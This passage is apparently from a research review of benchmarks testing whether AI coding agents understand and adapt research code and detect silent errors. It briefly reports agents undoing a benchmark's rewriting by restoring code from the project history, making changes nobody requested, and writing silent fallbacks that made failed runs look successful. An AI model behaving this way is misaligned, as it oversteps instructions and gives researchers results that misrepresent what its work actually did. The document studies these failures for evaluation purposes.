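Mahmud and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and three open models (Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5). They ran each model in two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its actions. Mini-SWE agent offers only a command line, while OpenCode has separate tools for searching and editing and can pass work to subagents. The 54 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified (28) and SWE-bench Pro (26), which has longer tasks. Each agent attempted each task 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 variants, for a total of 17,280 runs. The table gives averages over the four models.

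| Scaffold | Benchmark | Solved on original | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE agent | SWE-bench Verified | 89.1% | 1.25 points |
| Mini-SWE agent | SWE-bench Pro | 76.4% | 1.88 points |
| OpenCode | SWE-bench Verified | 81.2% | 1.65 points |
| OpenCode | SWE-bench Pro | 79.3% | 3.65 points |

Scores fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and in six of them the 95% interval excluded zero. No model was consistently the most robust. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE agent and 5.2 with OpenCode. The largest loss was 6.7 points, for Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. Three of the 26 tasks accounted for about two-thirds of that loss, and the other 23 lost roughly 2.5 points on average.

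The study is too small to show which tasks are sensitive to rewriting. With 20 runs in each condition, an agent's success rate on a task must change by about 25 points for the interval to exclude zero. Only 14 of the 432 task-agent pairings changed that much, which is no more than chance might produce. Some tasks became easier, including one on which MiniMax with OpenCode improved by 55 points. The overall direction is better evidence of a real effect, since success rates fell in 142 pairings and rose in 80. However, the evidence for an average loss depends on approximate intervals. The strictest calculation Mahmud and colleagues give has a margin of 7 to 8 points, larger than any average loss they found.

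### Larger losses when the names change

Chen and colleagues used mini-SWE agent throughout and averaged each result over three versions of every repository. Three of the models attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Solved on original | After renaming only | After all four changes | Average actions, original and fully changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 20 and 33 |
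| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11 and 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 46 and 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% | 51 and 92 |

The losses range from 6.0 to 14.4 points. The 14.4-point loss is from Gemini, which attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leaked answers, so that figure probably overstates the loss on the full benchmark. The largest loss across all 500 tasks was 11.2 points.

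Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. Rewording the issue didn't change the scores of GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4-mini and lowered DeepSeek's by 2 points, so the agents weren't relying much on the exact wording. For the two models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, exploring and locating code made up 81.6% and 83.6% of the additional actions. DeepSeek explored more than GPT-5.4-mini, often by running small pieces of code to see what they did, and its score fell less. That fits the idea that exploration can replace familiarity with the code, but two models are too few to establish it.

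Renaming also affected agents that only had to answer questions about a repository. On 144 such questions, all four changes together lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score from 70.4 to 65.7. DeepSeek's score fell only slightly, from 73.0 to 72.4, but the agent took 43% more actions.

### Why the two studies differ

Differences in how heavily the code was rewritten probably explain most of the gap. Mahmud and colleagues kept the familiar cues that let an agent go straight to a file it remembered. When Chen and colleagues made only local changes, agents lost 0.8 to 3.4 points from reordering and 1.2 to 2.8 from rewriting the code around the bug, similar to the losses Mahmud and colleagues found.

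A third study also suggests that the effect depends heavily on what the rewriting hides. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) routed imports through chains of four extra files, placed near-copies beside the file that needed fixing, and moved constants into separate data files. The average score of eight models on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the agents opened nearly three times as many files. These changes preserve the program's behaviour but complicate its structure, so the 17-point loss reflects the added complexity as well as any loss of familiarity.

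The scaffold can't explain the gap, because Mahmud and Chen both used mini-SWE agent, and the average loss was larger with Mahmud's other scaffold. The choice of models may have contributed, since three of Chen's four were small or inexpensive versions and GPT-5.1 may have done little reasoning. GPT-5.1 solved 44.6% of the original tasks, whereas Li and colleagues measured 65% for the older GPT-5 in the same scaffold. Yet a stronger model doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, since Opus 4.5 had the largest loss in Mahmud's study.

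The tasks differed too. Mahmud and colleagues chose ones that Opus 4.5 had already solved, and many of these may have been easy enough to solve despite some disruption. Chen's 500 tasks included many near the limit of what the models could do. All these losses are small compared with the 78% failure rate on rewritten single programs in the previous section, but that rate covered only faults the models had found before the rewrite, and those models couldn't run the code.

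### Reading a large drop

It would be easy to conclude from an 11-point loss that the agent had been matching names all along. But GPT-5.4-mini kept about three-quarters of its original score after all four changes, and DeepSeek kept more than nine-tenths. Memory of Django's file names can't explain those successes. (Memory of the fix might explain some of them, because a reworded issue still describes the same bug.)

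Readers also use names to work out what code is for. `QuerySet` suggests a set of database queries, while `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting, so the renaming replaces familiar names with misleading ones. Human programmers would also be slower with the renamed version and would probably make more mistakes. Neither study gave them the rewritten repositories, so we don't know how much of the loss is specific to AI. A better test of familiarity would use new names that are equally informative, such as `DatabaseRequest` for `QuerySet`. If scores fell as far with those, misleading names could not be the reason.

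Chen and colleagues tried to test whether familiarity explains the drop by using 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, which the model is unlikely to have seen. If the rewriting made code harder to work with, scores should fall on these tasks too. GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.27% of the tasks in each form, taking 8% more actions on the rewritten code. This weakly supports the familiarity explanation. The model solved only 19 tasks in each form, so a drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would be four or five tasks, which chance could hide. The model may also have solved only the easiest tasks, where misleading names do little harm.

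Extra searching is not a failure to understand the code either. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions on the original repository and 217 on the rewritten one, then submitted the same patch. The longer run is arguably better evidence of understanding, because the agent had to work out from the code which renamed method did the job. That run also came close to the limit of 250 actions per task, so some of the other failures may be cases in which the agent ran out of actions.

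The agents' records are more informative than the scores here. Mahmud and colleagues read 20 runs closely. In one, Opus 4.5 searched for a keyword from the issue and was misled by decoys containing it. This is a search problem that a person might also have. In another, Kimi saw a test fail on code in which a transformation had split a piece of text into two parts joined by a plus sign. Kimi blamed the harmless split and submitted its own faulty patch without trying to fix it. This is much closer to a failure of comprehension, because Kimi misunderstood what a line of code did and acted on the mistake.

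### Reading a small drop

A loss of one or two points doesn't show that an agent understood the code, because a memorized fix can still work after local rewriting. When OpenAI prompted GPT-5.2 about a Django login task, the model reproduced a two-line check from the human fix and identified the file and function it belonged in. Mahmud's transformations wouldn't rename that file or function, so an agent could insert the two lines from memory and pass even if the surrounding code had been rewritten.

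Some agents also undid the rewriting. In one of Mahmud's runs, MiniMax found in the project's history that the latest commit had introduced the odd-looking code, and restored the earlier version before making its final changes. In early trials, agents did this often enough that the researchers limited the number of decoys. Such a run is weak evidence of how the agent copes with unfamiliar code, and it pulls the average loss towards zero.

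Passing the tests is imperfect evidence. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, and the company has withdrawn its advice to use the benchmark. Mahmud and colleagues avoided impossible tasks by choosing ones that Opus 4.5 could solve. But OpenAI also found tests that check too little, so that incomplete fixes pass. On such tasks, an agent's score would not change if its patch was incomplete both before and after the rewriting.

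Even a perfect test of this kind would cover only part of what a researcher needs to know. The rewriting changes how the code looks but not what the correct fix is, so an agent that ignored the code and always applied the fix it remembered would score just as well after the rewrite. Adapting a pipeline often presents the opposite problem, where the code looks familiar but is no longer correct, as in the padding example. Testing whether an agent notices this requires a task that changes what the correct code is.

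## Benchmarks in which agents adapt real research code

*RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 12 extensions of published experiments, mostly from papers on language models. In extensions like these, researchers keep most of the original code and change one part to ask a new question. The correct code therefore differs from the original, and an agent can't succeed just by reproducing the original from memory. The agent receives the paper, its code and an expert's instructions, and edits the code. The researchers then run the edited code and compare the results with those of an expert's version, which they keep private.

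In the main comparison, the best agent was Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands, a scaffold that lets a model search and edit files over many steps. It succeeded in 33% of its attempts. The April 2026 revision adds Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded in 42%. Both models date from 2025, so current agents would probably do better.

### One extension from start to finish

One task extends WinoDict, a 2023 study of whether a language model can learn a made-up word from a definition in the prompt. An invented example in the same style is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too plard", followed by a note that "plard" means large. The model has to use the definition to work out whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase.

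The extension replaces the made-up word with a real one, such as "yellow", which now means large. The hypothesis is that overriding a known meaning is harder than learning a new word, and that the word's frequency may affect the difficulty. The agent has to change the code so that it does the following:

- draws replacement words from three groups (common words, rare words and all words), matching the part of speech of the original
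- puts each replacement in the right form, such as the past tense
- tests the language model Gemma 2 9B, with five solved examples in each prompt
- saves one file of results per group.

The instructions give exact cut-offs for which words count as common (the top 20% of nouns and the top 35% of adjectives) and name the library for changing word forms, but they don't specify which functions to edit. An agent that used the noun cut-off for adjectives would still produce three files of plausible scores.

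If a task always gives the same output, the agent's results must match the expert's exactly. For tasks whose output varies with the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), the researchers ran the expert's code with five seeds. They accept any result within two standard deviations of the mean.

The agents in RExBench could not run Python while they worked, so they had to judge what their changes would do only by reading the code. This makes RExBench closer to a comprehension test than ordinary agent work is. It also meant that agents lost points for slips, such as a wrong file path, that one trial run would have exposed.

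### Runs that finish with wrong results

Each agent attempted each task five times, for a total of 60 attempts. These counts for four models in OpenHands come from the success rates that Edwards and colleagues list for each task.

| Model | Did not finish | Finished with a wrong result | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33 | 11 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 21 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19 | 21 | 20 |
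| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 20 | 25 |

(The last row counts as finished three correct attempts that the paper lists as not having run. The paper's own text puts the wrong results at 6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 24 for Claude Sonnet 4.)

Opus 4.5 left runs unfinished less than half as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it finished with a wrong result almost twice as often. Edwards and colleagues warn that such errors increase as models get stronger. The number of wrong results does increase, but this seems to be mainly because more attempts produce a result at all. The share of finished runs that were wrong shows no clear trend, at 41% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 57% for GPT-5, 51% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 44% for Opus 4.5. A researcher could therefore infer little from a finished run about whether its result was correct.

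Edwards and colleagues traced the wrong results of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 by hand. About two-thirds came from faulty logic and the rest from wrong values, such as an incorrect setting or index. Most of the errors were easy to fix once found. Sixteen needed a small local fix, four a change of logic in one place, and four a wider revision. The errors were harder to find than to fix, and even the experts who had written the reference solutions sometimes struggled to trace the cause.

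Some of the faults were silent fallbacks, which the Fred Hutch guide warned about. In one task, the agent had to alter English sentences using their grammatical structure. Both models misused a class from a language-processing library, which raised an error. Their code caught the error and returned the original paper's version of the structure, so the script ran to the end without the requested change. In another case, GPT-5 misread what a library for measuring code complexity returns. Its script found no functions to measure, used a default value of 0.0 and reproduced the original paper's results exactly. A researcher could easily have concluded that the extension makes no difference.

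Other failures came from changes nobody had asked for. The instructions for one task, WinoDict, require the agent to leave the rest of the repository unchanged. In a different task, GPT-5 changed the path of an output file, so the scoring scripts couldn't find the results. That failure to follow instructions is little evidence of whether GPT-5 understood the experiment.

### Familiar ideas and missing information

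The agents did best on two tasks. One concerns a language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The original code trains a probe to read the board from the model's activations, labelling each square as black, white or empty. The agents had to change the labels so that each piece belongs to either the current player or the opponent, which means the labels swap at every turn. The four models in the table got this right in all 20 attempts. The other task was to remove a rule that ends training early, and they got it right in 18 of 20 attempts. On the remaining ten tasks, they succeeded in 39 of 200 attempts.

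Both of the easy extensions come from published follow-up papers, although nobody had published them as changes to the original code. The models may already have known the ideas, if not the exact solutions. Both extensions are also fairly small changes, and Edwards and colleagues found that tasks needing more new lines of code were harder, while a paper's citation count made no significant difference. Two tasks are too few to show whether these extensions were easy because the models knew the ideas or because the changes were small.

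But the size of an extension doesn't fully explain whether agents succeed. One of the smallest extensions only required running an existing experiment on a different model, and none of the 20 attempts at it ran. When Edwards and colleagues added hints about where to look, 16 of 20 succeeded. Evidently the agents could make the change but had missed information they needed. Across all the tasks, such hints raised Opus 4.5's success rate from 42% to 62%.

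More detailed hints sometimes exposed a weakness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Othello task in all five runs without hints. With step-by-step hints that named a helper function, it failed all five, although every run finished. It could write the logic itself but couldn't use the named function correctly. Adapting code often requires using other people's functions, and the model's perfect score without hints didn't reveal this problem.

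### Repairs to scientific software

*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) tests newer models on repairs to scientific software, with 119 tasks from 98 repositories in 20 scientific fields. In some tasks the agent starts from a known bug, while in others it has to find the cause of a suspicious result or connect parts of a program that don't yet work together. One task closely resembles the padding fault. A program that interprets chemical spectra uses a mask to mark which entries are padding, but the mask is reversed, so the program ignores the real peaks and keeps the padding.

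The agent can see some tests while it works. Hidden tests then check the same scientific principle under different conditions, such as another scale or ordering of the data, and the agent passes a task only if all of them succeed. Claude Opus 5 passed 47.9% of the tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro 42.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 40.3%. There were 119 tasks, so chance could account for gaps of this size.

Results differ much more between the visible and hidden tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro's patches passed every visible test, and Opus 5's scored 97%. Passing the visible tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent understood the fault. But most failed repairs were partly right, since each of the three agents averaged between 73% and 76% on the hidden tests.

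Xu and colleagues sorted the failed attempts by hand into four patterns.

| Failure pattern | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | All eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete scientific concept | 24 | 18 | 177 |
| Repair of the visible symptom only | 2 | 13 | 98 |
| Repair that doesn't cover the whole system | 21 | 21 | 211 |
| Repair that works only for the cases observed | 11 | 19 | 153 |

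The tasks suggest what such errors look like. One brain-imaging task uses numbered labels for regions. Averaging labels 3 and 5 gives 4, which is a different region, so a patch that averages them is conceptually wrong. In a task on magnetic resonance data, the agent must apply a correction everywhere the program loads data. Fixing one loader would leave the others uncorrected, and code that handled two signals but not four would work only for the observed cases.

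The boundaries between these patterns are a matter of judgement. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 48 failures in the third row and 6 in the fourth, while most other agents have similar numbers in both. Opus 5's low count of symptom-only repairs is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one set of labels.

To test whether missing scientific knowledge was the main obstacle, Xu and colleagues gave agents the same code for 91 tasks with and without explanations of the science. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 21 tasks with the explanations and 15 without them. GPT-5.6 Sol, at a slightly lower reasoning setting than in the main test, solved 29 with them and 33 without. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have relied on the supplied explanation too early instead of checking it against the code.

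*AInsteinBench* (Duston, Xin and colleagues, December 2025) contains 244 tasks from six large, long-lived codebases in fields such as quantum chemistry and molecular simulation. Some tasks are based on fixes that the projects' maintainers had accepted, and others ask the agent to rewrite modules that the researchers removed. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, solving 44.0% of the tasks overall, 59.3% of the easy ones and 30.2% of the hard ones. The strongest models opened or edited the relevant files in more than 70% of cases, so finding the right place in the code was not their main difficulty.

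One of the rewritten modules calculates the starting conditions for a wormhole simulation. It adds up a series of terms numbered from −*N* to *N*. The formula for the middle term divides by zero, but the term's limit is 1. All the other terms must be positive. The model's code left out the middle term and gave the terms numbered below zero a negative sign. The program ran, but one of its main outputs was 2.26 instead of 80.18. Changing two lines of the code corrected this output.

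Duston and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of physical understanding, since the negative terms amount to negative mass. That's fair, because a physicist would have been more likely to notice that the result made no sense. But the module's documentation prints the formula without the absolute-value signs that keep the terms positive, and the model apparently used the formula as printed.

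In another case, a calculation for a diamond crystal never converged because a symmetry function had one wrong sign. The agent noticed strange energies, decided they were in the wrong order, and added code in a different file to sort them, leaving the sign error uncorrected.

The benchmark also contains impressive repairs. In a molecular simulation, the calculated energy changed with a technical setting that shouldn't affect it. The agent worked out that the code lacked a correction for electrically charged systems, derived the formula and added it, which reduced the unwanted difference from about 1.3 kilojoules per mole to about 0.001. When the agent then made the numerical grid finer, the remainder shrank to 0.00002, which indicated that it came from rounding and approximation rather than missing physics. None of the existing tests required this last check, which is better evidence of understanding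 than passing them.

Agents still rarely get high scores on scientific code. Terminal-Bench's first science release has 70 tasks drawn from research workflows, and Claude Opus 5 solved 30% of them.

### Rewriting one missing function

In a narrower test, the agent must use a paper to rewrite a single function that has been removed from the paper's code. *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 28 such tasks from 23 papers on language processing. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, all now old, and the best unit-test score was 43%.

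Yan and colleagues attribute 43% of the agents' errors to incomplete comprehension. An agent would grasp the general method but leave out details that were only implicit in the paper, such as when a loop should stop. Some of these failures may be due to gaps in the papers. In work on reproducing social-science results, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) found that most errors came from incomplete descriptions of methods, and fewer from agents misunderstanding or ignoring those descriptions.

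The benchmark is also a weak test of whether an agent can read a codebase. o4-mini passed 10 of the 28 tasks when it had all the files, and 11 when Yan and colleagues removed the repository and left it only the paper. Most of the missing functions didn't depend much on the code around them.

### What each scoring method can miss

Hidden tests check what a program does, so a solution can pass even if it looks nothing like the expert's. However, they only catch errors in the cases they include. One task in *AInsteinBench* concerns RDKit, a chemistry library that should reject impossible molecules when building three-dimensional models, but was also rejecting some possible ones. The maintainers relaxed a threshold only for certain tightly bound rings. The agent relaxed it from 0.50 to 0.20 for every molecule and passed all the tests, because none of them contained an impossible molecule.

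The same benchmark also rejected a sound repair. An agent fixed a quantum-chemistry calculation that had failed to converge, and the result agreed with the reference to at least nine decimal places. The repaired program usually needed about 16 rounds of calculation, but the test allowed only nine, a requirement that was not in the original bug report.

Comparing final numbers, as RExBench does, checks the whole pipeline at once. It also allows any method that gives the right answer. To see how it can go wrong, suppose that an expert runs the correct version of the probe script from the padding example with five seeds and gets accuracies of 88%, 89%, 90%, 91% and 92%. The mean is 90% and the standard deviation is about 1.58 points, so the accepted range is:

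90 ± 2 × 1.58 = 86.8% to 93.2%

Whether the benchmark exposes the misunderstanding behind the padding fault depends on its data. If an agent leaves the fault in place but 95% of the prompts are full length, the earlier formula shows that its script reports 50 + 40 × 0.95 = 88%, which is inside the range. The fault would go undetected on any dataset with at least 93% full-length prompts. On the earlier dataset, where 40% were full length, the same code would report 66% and fail.

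A correct adaptation can also fall outside the range. Another agent might repair the index correctly, use a sixth seed and get 86.5%. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the results follow a bell curve, a correct program with a new seed will fall outside such a range about 14% of the time. If a task requires three independent numbers to be in range, at least one will miss about 37% of the time. RExBench reduces this risk by fixing the seeds where possible, and Edwards and colleagues found no case in which a correct solution failed or a wrong one passed. But fixing the seed doesn't guarantee the same random choices. With the same seed, a program that shuffles a word list before filtering it will select different words than a program that filters first, and both may be valid.

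An unstated requirement can have the same effect. Suppose the instructions for the probe ask for the middle layer of a model with 32 layers. The expert uses layer 16, while the agent uses layer 17 and gets 94%. Either choice is reasonable, but the agent fails. Edwards and colleagues revised their instructions several times to remove such ambiguities. This makes the scores more reliable but the tasks less like ordinary research, where instructions are often vague.

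A model used as a judge can read the code and may detect a fault that the test data doesn't trigger. In *LMR-BENCH*, the judge compared each function with the expert's and assessed whether the logic and the implementation were correct. Without an agent scaffold, GPT-4.1 passed the unit tests on 12 of the 28 tasks. Human reviewers considered 9 of its functions completely correct, while the judge approved only 2. Across the experiment, the judge and the humans agreed 62.5% of the time.

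Yan and colleagues suspect that the judge penalized valid solutions that looked different from the reference. Their tests may also have been too lenient, since they had only about three cases per function. Newer judges may well do better, but a judge that scores familiar-looking code higher has the same weakness these benchmarks try to detect in the agent.

### What a pass or a fail says about comprehension

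A pass is good evidence that the agent followed the relevant logic in that attempt if the answer was private, the accepted range was narrow and a faulty version would have given a clearly different number. The Othello task seems to meet these conditions reasonably well, except that the idea behind it has been published. If an agent has passed only tests it could see, a researcher can conclude little more than that the code passes those tests.

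Even an agent that scores well on RExBench has shown only part of what understanding research code requires. Experts had already checked that the original results could be reproduced, that the extension was feasible and that the instructions contained everything the agent needed. The agent never had to say that a method no longer applied, explain its code or find a fault in someone else's. It might also have reached the right number by a shortcut that only an audit of the run would reveal. Edwards and colleagues describe a good score as necessary, but not sufficient, for trusting an agent with research code.

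A failure is hard to interpret until someone has looked at the cause. Failures caused by a missing file, an altered output path or an arbitrary speed limit reveal almost nothing about whether the agent understood the analysis. A run that finishes with a wrong number because of a mistake in the logic is better evidence of misunderstanding, especially if the instructions were clear and the agent repeats the mistake.

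Running an agent several times on the same task shows both whether it can succeed and how reliably it does so. Opus 4.5 solved three of the RExBench tasks in all five attempts, four in none, and the other five in some but not all. On WinoDict, it succeeded twice and failed three times with the same paper, code and instructions. The two successes show that it could make the adaptation, but a researcher who ran it once would have been more likely to get a wrong answer.

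## How well models detect silent errors in research code

The errors behind the wrong results in RExBench were harder to find than to fix, so a model that found such errors reliably would remove much of the risk of using adapted code. The share of errors that each study's best model caught ranged from 21% to 99%.

These studies measure recall, the share of real errors that the checker flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are real errors. If a script has four errors and a checker raises six flags, three of them correct, its recall is 75% and its precision is 50%.

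### Kinds of silent error

A crash indicates a fault in almost any program. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) points out that silent bugs have no such universal sign, because the correct output depends on the function, the data and the context. Researchers can still look for some common kinds of silent bug.

Data leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into training. Suppose the training values are 2, 4 and 6 and the test value is 20. A script that centres the data should subtract the training mean, 4, which turns the test value into 16. If it subtracts the mean of all four values, 8, the test value becomes 12. The test example now looks less unusual than it is, and the model's score may be too high. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) cites a 2023 review that documented leakage errors affecting 329 papers in 17 fields.

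A script can also calculate the wrong metric correctly. On a set of 95 safe prompts and 5 dangerous ones, a classifier that labels every prompt safe is 95% accurate but catches none of the dangerous ones.

Averaging over the wrong axis is similar to using a wrong index, as in the padding fault. In a table with three models as rows and three tests as columns, averaging down the columns gives one number per test instead of one per model. Either way the script gets three numbers, so it will print the test averages beside the models' names. With four tests, the lengths wouldn't match and the script would probably crash.

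Sometimes a step is missing. Samsonau found a published repository for audio synthesis that lets the user set a random seed but never passes the seed to the random number generator. Anyone who repeats the experiment with the same seed gets a different split of the data, with no warning.

Finally, code can depart from the paper that describes it. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) gives an example in which a paper describes multiplying a layer's values by one learned number and adding another. The code first squeezes both numbers to between 0 and 1, so the network can never double a value or subtract from it. The code may work well, but the published results come from a method the paper doesn't describe.

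The fault may also be in software the researcher didn't write. *Ekka* (2026) describes 90 silent errors that users had reported in vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models. A correct analysis script can inherit errors like these, and a reviewer who reads only the script won't see them.

### Comparing code with its paper

Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested how well 21 models find places where a paper's code differs from what the paper describes. Their dataset has 611 discrepancies. Of these, 81 are real and come from GitHub bug reports and papers reporting attempts to reproduce the work. The other 530 are synthetic and were created by GPT-5, which altered the code of 204 projects. The dataset leaves out ordinary bugs, settings that users can change, and routine engineering details, so it doesn't measure how well models find bugs in general.

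Each model received a paper and its code and listed all the discrepancies it could find between them. GPT-5 did best, finding 45.7% of the real discrepancies (37 of 81) and 71.3% of the synthetic ones. Models that did well on the synthetic cases also tended to do well on the real ones, so synthetic cases seem good enough for ranking models, but they don't reliably predict how many real discrepancies a model will catch.

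Part of the gap comes from the different mix of synthetic and real cases. In 80% of the synthetic cases, the code does something different from what the paper describes, compared with 53% of the real ones. Most of the other real cases are omissions. Models were best at noticing that the code lacked a step described in the paper, and worst at noticing that the paper left out something important in the code.

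The two tasks differ in what the checker has to search for. A paper might describe 12 steps, and the checker can look for each one in the code. The code might contain 300 choices that the paper doesn't mention, such as how to name files or how to avoid dividing by zero. Perhaps one of them matters, such as a line that drops every prompt longer than 200 words before scoring. To find it, the checker has to judge which choices a reader would need to know about, without any guidance from the paper.

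*Dude* (2026) addresses this problem with a system in which some agents start from the paper and others start from the code and look for each important choice in the paper. Starting from the code produced many false alarms about trivial details, so the system filters those out. Recall and precision both improved on real discrepancies.

Much of GPT-5's difficulty in detecting discrepancies seems to be in knowing where to look, rather than in understanding the code. While building the dataset, Baumgärtner and Gurevych kept only the real discrepancies that GPT-5 could confirm when shown the paper, the code and the original report. GPT-5 had therefore confirmed all 81, but it found only 37 when it had to search for them. This doesn't prove that it understood all 81, because confirming a suggestion is easier than finding a problem, and models sometimes agree too readily.

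The flags were fairly reliable. For 12 papers on language processing, Baumgärtner and Gurevych manually checked the flags that matched no known discrepancy. They judged that 26 of 28 flags from Gemini 2.5 Pro were correct, as were 35 of 43 from GPT-5 and 43 of 64 from GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model. Misreading the code caused 12 of GPT-OSS 20B's 21 false alarms but none of the other two models' false alarms.

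The hand check also showed how incomplete the list of known discrepancies was. Excluding minor ones, the 12 papers had at least 67 discrepancies, of which GPT-5 found 57% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 43%. These percentages are probably too high, because the 67 leave out any discrepancy that the models and earlier readers all missed.

Errors in unpublished pipelines may be even harder to detect, because an assistant can't remember a method that exists only in a researcher's notes. Most of the leading models did worst on papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in their training data. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych withheld the paper and supplied only the code, the models still found about half as many real discrepancies as they had with the paper. Some repositories summarise the paper in their documentation, which may partly explain this, but the models may also have remembered some of the papers.

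### Checking for one known mistake at a time

Samsonau instead told the model what to look for. The tool, scicode-lint, has 66 questions about common mistakes, such as whether a script computes averages from data that include the test set. Claude models wrote the questions, and Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card, answers each one for a given file.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 short test files with 148 planted bugs. Scicode-lint found 126 of the bugs (85.1% recall), and 58.0% of its flags were correct (precision). Recall is unknown for most real research code because nobody has a full list of its bugs, but precision can be measured by checking the flags. Precision was 62% on code from 38 published papers. Samsonau had used those papers to improve the questions, so a better estimate comes from a fresh set of papers, where 40 of 74 flags (54%) were correct. With so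 few flags, the difference from the 58% on planted bugs could easily be due to chance. Claude Sonnet also checked the flags, so some of its verdicts may be wrong.

The amount of work this precision creates depends on how long each flag takes to check. At the ten minutes per flag assumed in the table, checking a hundred flags takes about 17 hours.

| Flags from scicode-lint | Precision | False alarms per 100 flags | Reviewer's time per real error |
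|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 58% | 42 | 17 minutes |
| Fresh set of published papers | 54% | 46 | 19 minutes |
| "Critical" flags, first set of papers | 24% | 76 | 42 minutes |

On the planted bugs, a reviewer checking 100 flags would spend seven of the 17 hours on false alarms. The tool would flag 58 real errors and miss about 10 others, or 15% of the total. It may still save time. The fresh papers produced 74 flags from 45 files, so 100 flags would cover about 60 files, and reading 60 research scripts closely would probably take much longer than 17 hours.

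Flags were least reliable for the most serious errors. In Samsonau's "critical" category, which includes data leakage, only 5 of 21 flags were correct. A reviewer would start with those flags, and might stop trusting the tool after a dozen false alarms.

Recall also varied widely by type of leakage. On hand-labelled notebooks, scicode-lint caught every case of preprocessing leakage, 18% of cases of repeated evaluation on the same test data, and no cases of overlap between the training and test sets.

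Adding a model to a human team doesn't guarantee better checking. Brodeur and colleagues compared teams checking published research with and without AI assistance, using models from 2025 or earlier. The assisted teams did no better overall, and assistance was associated with finding fewer major errors. Teams led by AI found fewer errors of every kind. Results may differ with newer models, but a model's score when it works alone doesn't measure how well people will use what it flags.

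Some flags that these studies count as false alarms are real errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted 150 errors, five in each document, and counted every other flag as false. If a checker flags four of the five planted errors and two real errors that were already there, its measured precision is 67%, although all six flags are correct. Samsonau's test files also had unplanned bugs, and scicode-lint found 27 of them.

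### From 30% to 99% on policy papers

The highest score comes from economics. Project APE, at the University of Zurich, used AI to write 1,000 papers between January and April 2026, each estimating the effect of a policy. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduces a codebook of research errors, called CRED, and a benchmark based on it to test whether AI can also check such papers.

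CRED covers false claims about a study as well as faulty code. In one of its examples, a paper reports that it used census data, applied a particular regression method, and found an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. A good checker should test each of these claims, because a false claim about the data source is an error even if the regression code is correct.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott compare models on one benchmark, so their results are good evidence of rapid progress. About 18 months before the September 2026 version of their paper, the first reasoning models caught around 30% of the errors. The best models caught five in six by February 2026, and Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99% in July. The lowest cost of catching half the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year.

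The 99% recall applies to papers with a single error, and recall fell when a paper had more than one. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested fewer models on papers with two errors and left out some of the newest, so we don't know how far Codex 5.6 Sol's recall would fall. Recall may have dropped because models search less thoroughly after finding one convincing error.

A checker is less likely to find every error when the code contains more of them, even if its recall stays the same. A checker that finds each error 99% of the time, independently of the others, will find all three errors in a piece of code 97% of the time. One that misses one error in six will find all three only 58% of the time.

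Papers with several errors may well be the normal case. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report by The Economist on what happened when Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran an AI checker on all 1,000 APE papers. It found none free of errors, and 842 with at least one severe error. (In a separate check of 100 papers accepted by top economics journals, with a human reviewing the serious errors, one in ten had a grave error. The Economist warns that the two checks aren't directly comparable.)

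The count of 842 depends on the checker's precision, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott studied separately with a human expert's help. They studied the precision of Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it, so the precision results and the 99% recall come from different models. A newer model might find more errors partly by raising more flags, which could lower its precision. The models' confidence scores were also too unreliable to decide which papers a human could skip.

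### Why the scores disagree

The table's first row comes from *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, which tested models on 91 errors that had led to corrections or retractions of published papers.

| Study | Model | Errors | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* | o3 | 91 real errors in published papers | 21.1% | 6.1% |
| Baumgärtner and Gurevych | GPT-5 | 81 real discrepancies | 45.7% | 81.4% (flags outside the known list, 12 papers) |
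| Baumgärtner and Gurevych | GPT-5 | 530 synthetic discrepancies | 71.3% | not measured |
| Samsonau | Qwen3-8B | 148 planted bugs | 85.1% | 58.0% |
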